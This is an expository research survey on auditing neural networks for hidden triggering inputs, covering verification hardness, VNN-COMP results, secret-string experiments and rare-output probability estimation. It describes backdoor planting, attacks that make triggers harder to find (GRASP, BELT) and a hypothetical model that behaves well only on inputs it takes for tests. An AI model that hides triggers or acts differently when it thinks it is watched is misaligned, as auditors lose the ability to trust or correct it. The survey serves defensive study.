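All this also applies to networks, through the reduction from 3SAT. A random formula with 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses becomes a network with 10,000 hidden units. Almost every network produced this way is safe, but nobody knows an efficient method that proves it for most of them as the formulas grow. So ruling out a triggering input can be hard for typical networks in a distribution as well as for rare exceptions. An auditor who knew how these networks were made could still be extremely confident that hers was safe, without a proof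 for that particular network.

### Noise on the weights

The networks built from formulas have carefully matched weights, so a little noise might make them easy to check. Noise has this effect in linear programming. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, is fast in practice but takes exponential time on some specially constructed examples. Spielman and Teng explained this in 2004 by showing that adding a little random noise to any linear program makes the method's expected running time polynomial.

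Soltanalian proves that noise of this kind doesn't make complete verification easy. The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer, whose weights and constants lie between −1 and 1. Each of these numbers receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2<sup>−11</sup>, or about 0.0005. The noisy values are then limited to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded to a fixed number of binary digits. The allowed inputs and the threshold stay the same.

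The proof starts from the network that counts satisfied clauses. For formulas with a gap, the network's largest output is either m/3 or at most 0.3m. Soltanalian sets the threshold halfway between these two values, at 19m/60, so the largest output is at least m/60 away from it in both cases.

Changing one weight changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of the change, whatever the input. These multiples add up to at most 23m over the whole network. Since the average size of Gaussian noise is about 0.8 standard deviations, the output moves on average by at most about

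0.8 × 2<sup>−11</sup> × 23m ≈ 0.009m.

The margin of m/60, about 0.017m, is nearly twice the upper bound on the average total disturbance. Both the margin and this bound grow in proportion to m, while random fluctuations in the total disturbance grow only like the square root of m. Soltanalian deduces that the noisy network has the same answer as the original with probability at least 1 − e<sup>−m/8</sup>. With 1,000 clauses, the margin is 16.7, the average total disturbance is at most 9, and the chance that the answer changes is below 10<sup>−54</sup>.

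The argument would fail for formulas without a gap, because a single unsatisfied clause changes the largest output by a fixed amount while the disturbance grows with the network. Soltanalian illustrated this by combining copies of a small network and measuring how much noise the sensitivity bound allowed. When every copy encoded an unsatisfiable formula, the allowed noise fell only slightly, from 0.00115 with 1 copy to 0.00113 with 128. When only one copy encoded an unsatisfiable formula, the allowed noise fell to 0.0000085.

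To state the conclusion we need one more class. *BPP* contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time program can answer correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every instance, if the program may make random choices. Suppose a complete verifier ran in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network. One could then decide whether a gap formula is satisfiable as follows:

1. Build the formula's network, repeating the formula if necessary so that it has at least 64 clauses.
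2. Add the noise.
3. Run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time and read off its answer.

The verifier would run out of time in at most 1 percent of cases, and the noise would change the answer in fewer than 0.04 percent. Imperfections in generating the noise would add at most another 1 percent to the chance of failure. Every problem in NP would then be in BPP, which most theorists consider about as unlikely as P = NP.

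The theorem rules out the optimistic explanation that some networks are hard to verify only because their weights line up exactly. It establishes nothing about trained networks, as Soltanalian acknowledges, because an adversary still chooses the network to which the noise is added. The noise is also too small to hide the formula that the adversary encoded in the weights. The original weights are all multiples of 1/6, so rounding each noisy weight to the nearest multiple recovers the formula. Soltanalian adds that efficient verification may still be possible for networks with few inputs, few units that can switch, or large margins from training.

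Noise that changes the formula itself, by contrast, can make the problem easier. In the model in *Smoothed Complexity Theory* (2012), an adversary writes a formula with many clauses per variable, and a random process then negates each literal with a small probability. The result is probably unsatisfiable, and an efficient method can prove it. *Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation* (2021) shows that these formulas are as easy to refute as random ones with the same number of clauses, and interprets the worst cases as "islands of pathology". In Soltanalian's network, noise would have to turn a weight of 1 into −1 to negate a literal, which practically never happens at a standard deviation of 0.0005. Whether smoothing helps therefore depends on whether the noise is strong enough to change the underlying problem.

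### Networks with random weights

At the other extreme are networks whose weights are entirely random, as they usually are before training starts. For these networks, some triggering inputs are easy to find. Take a network with k hidden units and d inputs,

N(x) = (1/√k) × [a₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + … + a<sub>k</sub> ReLU(w<sub>k</sub>·x)],

where each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random and each wⱼ is a list of d random weights with variance 1/d. Let x be an input of length √d. Each wⱼ·x then behaves like a standard normal variable, and the output is typically about 0.7 above or below zero. The gradient, which points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, also has a length of about 0.7. A step of length 1 or 2 along the gradient, or directly against it, is therefore usually enough to change the output's sign. With 10,000 inputs, x has a length of 100, so the step changes it by only 1 or 2 percent.

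This calculation assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant during the step. Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that, for most random ReLU networks whose layers narrow with depth, gradient descent finds changes of this relative size that flip the output on most inputs. Bubeck and co-authors proved in 2021 that a single gradient step is enough to find such a change for random networks with one hidden layer, including wide ones.

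The behavior in these theorems is a change of sign, which isn't rare. About half of all inputs to a random network give a positive output, so an input with a negative output usually has one with a positive output nearby. If a behavior is rare, the gradient at ordinary inputs may contain no information about it. An example is the one-unit network that outputs 1 on a single string of 60 bits and 0 on all others. On any string that differs from the trigger in two or more places, the unit is off, and it stays off if the input changes slightly. The gradient there is zero, so the auditor can't use it to search for the trigger.

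The theorems also show only how to find a triggering input where such inputs are plentiful, so an auditor who follows the gradient and finds nothing has not ruled one out.

### What an average-case claim would need

Trained networks are neither adversarial nor purely random. Experiments can measure how well verifiers do on particular trained networks, but a theorem about typical ones needs a distribution over them. The obvious choice is to fix the architecture, the data and the training procedure, and let the starting weights and the order of the examples be random. The theorem also has to specify the behavior and the set of allowed inputs.

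*Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* covers worst-case detection and also proposes something close to this, an average-case version that draws networks from a distribution conditioned on whether a backdoor exists. It reports a conjecture that the average-case version is easy but doesn't give the details.

Without the conditioning, the claim could be trivial. If 99.9 percent of training runs produced a network with some triggering input, a program that always answered "yes" would be right about almost every network without looking at the weights. One remedy is to draw networks with and without triggering inputs equally often. Another is to use the rule for refutation algorithms, under which a "safe" answer must always be correct and an "unknown" counts as a failure. The refutation rule is closer to what an auditor needs, but it is only useful if many networks in the distribution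 are safe.

The training data is a more basic obstacle. Efficiency is defined by how running time grows with problem size, so the theorem needs a sequence of larger and larger training runs. For random 3SAT, one sentence defines the formulas of every size. For language models, someone would have to define mathematically what the text of the web would look like at ten times its present size, or replace it with an artificial source of data and show that the replacement doesn't affect the answer. No one has yet produced a satisfactory formalization. Until someone does, the claims that trained networks are typically hard to check and that they are typically easy to check are both too vague to prove.

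## What has been found on trained networks

There is no theorem about typical trained networks, so the evidence comes from running verifiers and searches on them. Verifiers can now determine whether any input triggers the behavior in most of the problems in their developers' own competition, but the networks there are far smaller than language models. Searches for hidden triggers sometimes recover nearly all of them and sometimes do no better than random guessing.

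### The 2026 verification competition

Since 2020, the developers of verification programs have compared them in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each test case consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a description of the bad outputs and a time limit, within which the program must decide whether any allowed input produces a bad output. The organizers ran all the programs on rented machines of equal cost, most with a single graphics processor. Programs earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

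The winner, α,β-CROWN, is a branch-and-bound verifier. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 percent. It proved that 1,982 of these had no triggering input and found one in each of the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Weights and constants | Inputs | Time limit per case | Cases settled |
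|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | under 2 minutes | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
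| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Verifiers have become much faster on the collision-avoidance cases. When Katz and colleagues introduced these cases in 2017, checking one took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. Verifiers now have tighter bounds and faster hardware, but the problem is still as hard in the worst case.

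A larger network isn't always harder to check. VGG-16 is almost 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 case and only 62 percent of the transformer cases. Some of the VGG-16 cases allow only one pixel to change, so few units can switch on or off. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

The people who proposed the benchmarks selected the cases, so these percentages aren't success rates on typical networks. For the transformers and for the classifiers with 100 and 200 classes, they left out cases that a fast bounding method could prove. A less selective test used six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. It ran out of time on 5 percent of the 60,000 cases, and on 14 percent for the worst network.

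The selection of test cases can also make a program look more accurate than it is. ACT, another entrant, got a perfect score by reporting all 200 transformer cases safe. But the benchmark's makers had already removed most cases in which an attack could find a triggering input, so the organizers would rarely have caught a program that wrongly answered "safe". ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score here is weak evidence of its accuracy.

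None of the networks generates text. Each sentence classifier takes as input 30 numbers derived from a separate language model's representation of a sentence, and the proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model. The models in Jane Street's contest have 671 billion weights, almost 5,000 times as many as VGG-16 and about 9 million times as many as the vision transformers in the table.

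The questions are also narrower. Most cases allow only small changes around one input, while an auditor of a language model has to consider every prompt. The safety certificates are an exception because their proofs have to cover every state of the system that the network controls, but those networks have at most six inputs.

### Whether training made these networks easier

The high scores on small trained networks are little evidence that training makes networks easy to check, because verifiers also did well on networks of similar size built to be hard. The competition included 100 networks built from random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four programs settled all 100 within the time limit of 100 seconds per network. Formulas of this size are easy for modern solvers because exponential growth makes a practical difference only on larger ones.

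Ruling out a triggering input can be much harder than finding one, as the results on the formula networks show. The programs NNV, n2v and ACT each found a triggering input for all 50 satisfiable formulas. For the 50 unsatisfiable formulas, ACT proved in one case that no triggering input exists, and the other two programs proved this in none.

There is better evidence about training in a benchmark called ReluSplitter, which rewrites trained networks without changing what they compute. Some units in a trained network stay on, or stay off, for all the allowed inputs, so a verifier never has to split on them. ReluSplitter replaces such units with ones that switch. Suppose z always lies between 1 and 3. Then ReLU(z) equals z, and one can also write it as

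2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

The result is the same for every input, but the verifier now has two units to split on where it had none. The two best programs still settled all 120 cases. PyRAT, third overall, settled 78 percent, although it had settled all the original collision-avoidance cases. How hard a network is to check therefore depends on its weights as well as the function it computes, and the trained weights were easier to check than the rewritten ones.

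Verifiers can also find triggering inputs that ordinary searches miss. Another benchmark contains triggering inputs planted where gradient search is unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN found one in 45 of the 60 cases, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that relies on gradient search, found none.

The reliability of a "safe" answer depends on the program that gives it. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid triggering input, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that programs output a proof with every "safe" answer so that others can check it.

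### How many activation patterns trained networks use

In the worst case, the number of activation patterns grows exponentially with a network's depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the average is much lower for networks with random starting weights. It is at most about the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, however deep the network is. In their experiments, the count stayed close to this level during training, even when they trained networks to memorize data, a task that should produce as many patterns as possible.

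The collision-avoidance networks have 300 units and five inputs. If they behave like the networks in these experiments, they have around 300<sup>5</sup> (2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>) patterns, out of a conceivable 2<sup>300</sup> (2 × 10<sup>90</sup>). Solving a linear program for each pattern would still take far too long. Verifiers finish in seconds because a single bound can exclude a huge number of patterns.

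Like the limit on regions for a single layer, this limit is too high to help when a network has thousands of inputs. Even if the count is low, the auditor doesn't know which pattern contains a triggering input, and a well-hidden trigger may occupy only one pattern.

### Sixteen secret strings

A 2026 experiment, published as a forum post, tested more directly whether ordinary training can hide a triggering input. The experimenters trained small networks to give a high score to 16 secret bit strings and a low score to all others, then tried to recover the secret strings from the trained networks.

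In the first part of the experiment, the strings had 28 bits, so each network could be run on all 268 million possible inputs. The networks had memorized their secrets almost perfectly. In most networks, no other string scored as high as the lowest-scoring secret, and in the rest at most about five did.

The experimenters used two kinds of training data. In *balanced* training, half of the examples were secrets and half were random strings. In *near-miss* training, half were random strings and half were copies of a secret with each bit flipped with a small probability. A copy with even one flipped bit counted as wrong, so the network had to learn to reject strings nearly identical to a secret.

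Most of the searches used *hill climbing*, which starts from a string, changes one or two bits at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the network's score. Others followed the gradient or took their starting strings from the weights. Each search had about 2 percent of the computing time the exhaustive check would need. With that budget, random guessing would find about 0.3 of the 16 secrets on average. The table gives the average number of secrets the best search recovered, for ReLU and three other kinds of unit.

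| Unit | Balanced, 1 layer | Balanced, 2 layers | Balanced, 3 layers | Near-miss, 1 layer | Near-miss, 2 layers | Near-miss, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16 | 4.25 | 2 |
| Squared ReLU | 16 | 16 | 14.5 | 16 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Bilinear | 14.75 | 14.75 | 12 | 12.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| SwiGLU | 16 | 13.75 | 9.5 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best search always recovered more than half of the secrets when training was balanced. With near-miss training and three layers, it recovered between 0.25 and 2 secrets, which in some cases is no better than guessing. All the reported values are multiples of 0.25, so each is probably an average over only about four networks.

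A single unit is enough to show why near-misses make such a difference. Let s be the number of bits in which an input agrees with one of the secrets. A random 28-bit string agrees in 14 bits on average, and in more than 20 bits less than 1 percent of the time. If the network only has to reject random strings, it can use a unit that computes

ReLU(s − 14).

This gives an output of 14 on the secret and at most 6 on more than 99 percent of random strings. It also lets hill climbing find the secret. About 43 percent of random strings turn the unit on, and from any of these, each correct change raises the output by 1, so the search reaches the secret after at most 13 changes.

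Near-misses rule this solution out. A string with 27 correct bits would score 13, almost as much as the secret, and training would penalize the network for that. The network could instead use

ReLU(s − 27),

which gives 1 on the secret and 0 on all other strings. As in the earlier network with a single 60-bit trigger, the search then has no slope to follow unless only one bit is wrong. Real trained networks are less tidy than these two units, but the results fit this explanation.

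Near-miss training didn't protect networks with a single hidden layer. The best search still recovered between 12.75 and 16 secrets from them, probably because each unit in such a network compares the input directly with a stored pattern. The unit ReLU(s − 27) has no slope, but anyone who can see its weights can read the secret from their signs. In the ReLU and squared-ReLU networks, reading strings off the weights this way found about five of the secrets when there was one hidden layer, and at most 0.5 on average when there were more. Hill climbing from those strings was one of the two strongest methods. In deeper networks, many units may recognize a secret together, with none of them containing the whole string.

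### Training a network to read the weights

In the second part of the experiment, the experimenters produced thousands of small networks with known secrets. They trained a transformer on most of these networks to work out the secrets from the weights, then tested it on the rest.

One set of 7,680 networks had three hidden layers and 64-bit secrets, which are too long for exhaustive search. The transformer's 16 best guesses included 1.82 of the 16 secrets on average, and its 1,024 best guesses included 3.28. Reading signs from the weights found 1.51, and hill climbing from those strings raised this to 1.68. The other searches found essentially none.

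There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> strings of 64 bits, so a thousand random guesses would almost never include a secret. The weights therefore contained information the transformer could use, but much more about some secrets than others. The transformer typically assigned a probability of about 1 in 5,000 to the most exposed secret in each network. The probability it assigned to the best-hidden secret was less than a hundred times the chance that a random guess would be right.

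The other two sets contained three-layer networks with 34-bit secrets and one-layer networks with 48-bit secrets. For the three-layer networks, the transformer's 1,024 best guesses contained only 0.04 secrets on average, even though the secrets were shorter. These networks had half as many units per layer, and the transformer overfit its training examples, so this doesn't show that longer secrets are easier to read. For the one-layer networks, the transformer found 10.47 secrets in 1,024 guesses, while hill climbing from the signs of the weights found 15.74.

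The experiment is evidence that ordinary training can leave triggers that are hard to find. Nobody designed these weights to hide a trigger, yet a plausible choice of training examples was enough to make every search the experimenters tried fail. But the failure of several methods doesn't prove that no efficient method exists, and the experimenters didn't try a complete verifier. The networks were also tiny and memorized arbitrary strings, whereas a trigger in a language model may have a meaning, which could help an auditor guess it or give the model other associations that reveal it.

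### One backdoor, many triggers

The networks with secret strings are an extreme case, because almost nothing except the 16 secrets triggers the behavior. Many more inputs usually trigger a backdoor in an image classifier. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two standard kinds of classifier, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. They added a trigger to 5 or 10 percent of the training images and labeled those images with a target class. Depending on the attack, the trigger was a small patch, a faint pattern over the whole image, a slight warping, or a pattern that varied by image.

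They then searched for *alternative triggers*, changes to an image that look different from the planted trigger but have the same effect. The search relied on knowing both the target class and the planted trigger. They compared the network's internal values on images with and without the trigger, and took the average difference as the direction in which the trigger pushes those values. For each image, they then looked for a change that produced the target class and pushed the internal values in that direction.

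When each pixel could change by up to about an eighth of the brightness range, the search succeeded on 63 to 100 percent of images, depending on the network, the data and the type of trigger. On one network, the planted trigger worked on 60 percent of images, while the alternatives worked on nearly all.

Knowing the planted trigger didn't make the search more successful. Abad and colleagues also ran a simpler search on the ResNet-18 networks that used only the target class. With the same limit on pixel changes, it did at least as well as the search that used the trigger in all twelve combinations of data and trigger. But the search needed the target class. When it accepted any wrong class, it rarely ended at the target, and for one network it did so only 1 percent of the time. An auditor can try every class of a 200-class classifier as the target, but has no complete list of bad behaviors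 to try for a language model.

The success rates overstate how well such a search detects backdoors, because changes of this size can make most ordinary image classifiers output a chosen class even without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the target class doesn't prove that a change uses the backdoor, so they also compared the internal values. If all changes of this size count as allowed inputs, the answer to the trigger question is "yes" for almost every such network, with or without a backdoor, as it is for language models that can be jailbroken.

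The internal values help explain why a backdoor is easy to activate. In one network, Abad and colleagues started from the values for ordinary images and moved them step by step in the trigger's direction. The average probability of the target class rose smoothly from about 7 percent to about 90 percent at three-fifths of the distance, and to nearly 100 percent at the full distance. A search with access to these values can follow this steady rise, and many changes to the image can move the values in that direction.

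For the same reason, a backdoor is hard to remove. One repair method, BAN, reduced the planted trigger's success rate to between 8 and 21 percent on networks trained to recognize ten classes, but the search for alternative triggers still succeeded on 74 to 87 percent of images. A second method, NAD, reduced the planted trigger's success rate to between 7 and 10 percent, but the alternatives still worked on 63 to 85 percent. If a known trigger stops working after a repair, an auditor therefore has little evidence that the repaired network has no triggering inputs.

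### What a wrong guess reveals

How long a search takes depends on more than the number of working triggers. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, count a search as successful if it finds any trigger that works often enough, planted or not. They ask how many queries an auditor needs if she sees only the class that the network outputs. She knows the target class, every candidate trigger and every network that hers might be, but not which of those networks she has.

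In two constructed families of networks, each network responds to exactly one candidate trigger, and the same candidate works on the corresponding network in the other family. A wrong candidate makes the network output some other class. In the first family, that class can rule out about half of the remaining candidates with each query, while in the second a query may rule out only one.

| Possible networks | Queries needed, informative classes | Queries needed, less informative classes | Queries needed if she learns only whether the target class appeared |
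|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

The first column of query counts grows with the logarithm of the number of possible networks, and the other two grow in proportion to the number itself. Hwang and Seok trained ResNet-18 classifiers to reproduce both families at these three sizes, and the query counts matched the theory. Because they designed the responses, the result shows what can happen, but not how often it happens in networks trained for other purposes.

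The secret-string networks differed in the same way. After balanced training, a wrong string's score showed whether the search was getting closer to a secret. After near-miss training, the score in the deeper networks showed little more than that the string was wrong, so the search had to guess.

When the auditor learns nothing from wrong guesses, she relies on many triggers working. If one candidate in 1,000 works, a random sample of 5,300 has a more than 99 percent chance of including a working trigger. If only 16 of the 64-bit strings work, she would need about 10<sup>18</sup> guesses on average.

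Jane Street's warmup model often reacted to the mere mention of pi, which put it closer to the favorable case than the two large models whose triggers nobody fully identified.

An attacker can deliberately make a planted trigger harder to find. Hwang and Seok describe two published attacks on image classifiers that do this. GRASP shrinks the region around the trigger in which the backdoor still responds, which makes the trigger harder to find by gradient search. BELT suppresses the response to imprecise copies of the trigger. The planted trigger still works in both cases. A developer might also cause this problem unintentionally by training a model to react to one phrase and ignore similar ones.

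## Estimating how likely a triggering input is instead of finding one

An auditor whose searches find nothing can ask a different question about the same network. If inputs arrive at random from some distribution D, what is the chance that the next one triggers the behavior? She wants to know

p = Pr[N(x) ≥ t], with x drawn from D.

If the inputs are discrete and D gives every allowed input some chance of appearing, p is zero exactly when no input triggers the behavior. But a positive p can be small enough to ignore. A model that answers a billion prompts a day would take about 270 million years to answer 10<sup>20</sup> prompts, so a behavior with p = 10<sup>−20</sup> would almost certainly never appear.

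### What sampling can establish

The simplest way to learn about p is to draw inputs from D and run the network on them. If she draws s inputs, the chance that none of them triggers the behavior is

(1 − p)<sup>s</sup> ≈ e<sup>−ps</sup>.

This falls to 5 percent when ps = ln 20, or about 3. After s samples without a hit, she can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that p is at most 3/s. After a million samples without a hit, p could still be as high as three in a million, which would mean about 3,000 triggering inputs in a billion uses.

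This bound holds for every network, whatever its size or weights. If she only cares about absolute error, about 18,500 samples are also enough to estimate p to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. NP-hardness doesn't prevent this, because she accepts a small chance of being wrong and doesn't try to distinguish a tiny p from zero.

Estimating a small p to within a given percentage takes far more samples. With h hits, the relative error is about 1/√h, so an error of 10 percent takes about 100 hits, or about 100/p samples. For p = 10<sup>−9</sup>, that is 100 billion runs of the network.

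### Counting solutions

The network built from a 3SAT formula shows how hard p can be to compute. Let D choose each of the n inputs to be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

p = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2<sup>n</sup>.

For the formula with three variables and two clauses, six of the eight assignments satisfy it, so p = 3/4. Computing p exactly for every such network means being able to count the satisfying assignments of an arbitrary 3SAT formula.

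Problems of this kind form the class *#P* (pronounced "sharp P"). An NP problem is to decide whether any proof passes a quick check, and the corresponding #P problem is to count the proofs that pass. Counting satisfying assignments is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

Counting the triggering inputs is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, since the count shows whether the number is zero, and it appears to be much harder. Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time program with access to exact counts could decide every question in the polynomial hierarchy. Counting is also #P-complete for the satisfying assignments of formulas with two literals per clause, even though deciding whether such a formula has any is easy.

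A rough relative estimate of p would be enough for an auditor, but computing one is about as hard as answering the trigger question. Suppose a method could estimate p to within a factor of 1,000 for every network. If the formula is unsatisfiable, p is 0, so the estimate must be 0. If the formula is satisfiable, at least one of the 2<sup>n</sup> assignments works, so p is at least 2<sup>−n</sup> and the estimate must be positive. The method would therefore decide 3SAT, and the same argument works for any other factor. A rough estimate is still easier than an exact count. Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that a randomized program with a fast method for answering NP questions could estimate any such count to within a few percent.

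For any network, about 3/δ random samples are enough to distinguish whether the probability p of a triggering input is zero or at least some small tolerance δ. But when δ = 2<sup>−n</sup>, where n is the number of input bits, sampling is no better than trying every assignment of those bits. A method that worked on every network, with running time polynomial in the number of digits in δ, would solve 3SAT in polynomial time. Sampling is therefore practical for a tolerance of one in a million, but a tolerance of 10<sup>−30</sup> requires a method that exploits something about the particular network.

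### Why the estimate could be useful

Developers reduce rare failures mainly by *adversarial training*. A team searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and the developers train the model on those inputs until it stops. If the team finds no such inputs, the developers have nothing to train on. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposes in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding an input that leads to one. It calls these rare failures *tail events* and, in later work, calls the task *low probability estimation*.

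Such an estimate could also guide training. If it is a smooth function of the weights, gradient descent can lower it, just as ordinary training lowers the average error. Developers could then reduce the risk of a behavior that nobody has seen the model produce.

Suppose a detector flags an action only when 20 quantities are all too large. For each quantity, an auditor might identify a feature inside the network that makes it large, and find by sampling that the feature is active on 1 percent of inputs. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability 0.01<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>−40</sup>, which is too small to estimate by sampling inputs directly. But if the same cause activates all of them, the probability is 1 percent. The auditor therefore has to find out how the features depend on each other, and assume independence only where she sees no reason against it.

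Estimating the probability of an output can be far easier than finding an input that produces it. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find a prompt that produces a chosen output. But the outputs look random, so 2<sup>−256</sup> is a sensible estimate of the chance of any one of them.

The Alignment Research Center is especially interested in a model that behaves well only on inputs it classifies as likely tests. On rare occasions, such a model will misclassify a test as real use and act harmfully. A harmless model would take a complex harmful action only by chance, which is even less likely. If the two probabilities were 10<sup>−12</sup> and 10<sup>−40</sup>, an estimate that was off by a factor of a million would still distinguish the models.

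### Being right on average

No efficient method can give good relative estimates for every network unless P equals NP, so the Alignment Research Center settles for estimates that are right on average. For example, suppose a function on M possible inputs is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on a single input, and nobody can efficiently tell which. The true probability of a 1 is either 0 or 1/M. Without more information, the best estimate is the average of the two, 1/(2M), even though it is wrong in both cases.

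The same approach works for 3SAT. If the m clauses of a formula were independent, a random assignment would satisfy all of them with probability (7/8)<sup>m</sup>. Take the Alignment Research Center's example:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅)

The independence estimate is (7/8)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.67. The true value is 20/32 = 0.625, because each clause excludes four of the 32 assignments and no assignment violates two clauses.

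For a random formula with 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses, the estimate is about 10<sup>−348</sup>. Almost every such formula is unsatisfiable, so the true value is almost always 0. But the estimate equals the average true value over all such formulas, so an auditor who knows only that the formula is random has no reason to prefer another number.

If the formula was chosen because it has many solutions, the estimate is far too low. Someone making the estimate can correct it for structure they notice. For instance, if two clauses both contain x₁, making x₁ true satisfies both, so the chance of satisfying the pair is 0.78 rather than (7/8)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.77. With 20 clauses that all contain x₁, the correction is large. Training is also a selection process, so a trained network's weights are nothing like a random draw, and the estimate has to account for why training produced them.

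### Rare outputs of small language models

The first experiments, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), estimated how often a small transformer ranks one particular token highest as the next token, a behavior simple enough to check. The models had one, two or four layers. The prompts came from eight input distributions, each of which drew tokens independently, for example as random hexadecimal characters or as English words in no particular order. For each distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>, and they allowed each method about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model. With that budget, plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

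They compared two families of methods. The first, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the behavior is more common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose a network responds only to a string of 20 ones, and D makes each bit 0 or 1 with equal probability, so p = 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million. If the auditor instead makes each bit 1 with probability 0.9, about 12 percent of her samples trigger the response. That string is (0.5/0.9)<sup>20</sup> times as likely under D, so she gives each hit a weight of 7.8 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. Multiplying the hit rate by this weight gives 9.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, which equals p, and she needs perhaps a thousand samples to estimate it.

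The hard part is finding the better distribution. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses the gradient to estimate how much each token at each position raises the target's score, then draws tokens with higher estimates more often, though it still draws each token independently. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

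*Activation extrapolation* can produce an estimate even if no sample triggers the behavior. It runs the model on ordinary samples, records the internal values (activations) just before the output, and extrapolates to rarer ones. The simpler of its two methods fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The better method splits each sample's activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines the first part of every sample with the second part of every other. This turns 65,000 samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token.

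Importance sampling performed best at all three model sizes. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a shorter account of the work, the gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. The method that combines parts of activations came third. The bell curve method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

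This ranking is disappointing for ruling out hidden behaviors, because importance sampling has to find triggering inputs. Training a network to lower the estimate means training it on the inputs that the sampling finds, which is adversarial training again. A search that could not find the secret strings in the deeper networks trained to memorize them would also fail to give a useful estimate for those networks.

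The ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton used a score that penalizes underestimates more heavily. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the penalty is

r − ln r − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite penalties, each method's estimates in the original comparison were first adjusted with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an auditor who needs an estimate doesn't have the true probabilities. They designed a score that stays finite at zero and reran the comparison without the adjustment. Importance sampling then often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and estimates from the combined activations were too high.

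Parulekar and Liu added a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a set of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target, copies the rest, changes the copies slightly, and repeats. If each round keeps half, 30 rounds reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with combining activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, combining activations did better because it tends to overestimate.

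Both activation methods can count activations that no real prompt produces, as can the convex relaxations used by incomplete verifiers. Neither method gives a proven bound, and Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certificates. The evidence for all these methods comes from models with at most four layers and outputs one token long, whereas a harmful plan takes many tokens.

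### Following a distribution through the layers

A *mechanistic estimate* is deduced from a network's weights and structure, without running the network on samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-developed method. It applies to networks of fully connected layers with random weights, and estimates a particular network's average output when the inputs are independent standard normal variables.

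Their method, *cumulant propagation*, summarizes the activations in each layer by a few statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means. The second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution, everything from the third order on is zero. The second-order version works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
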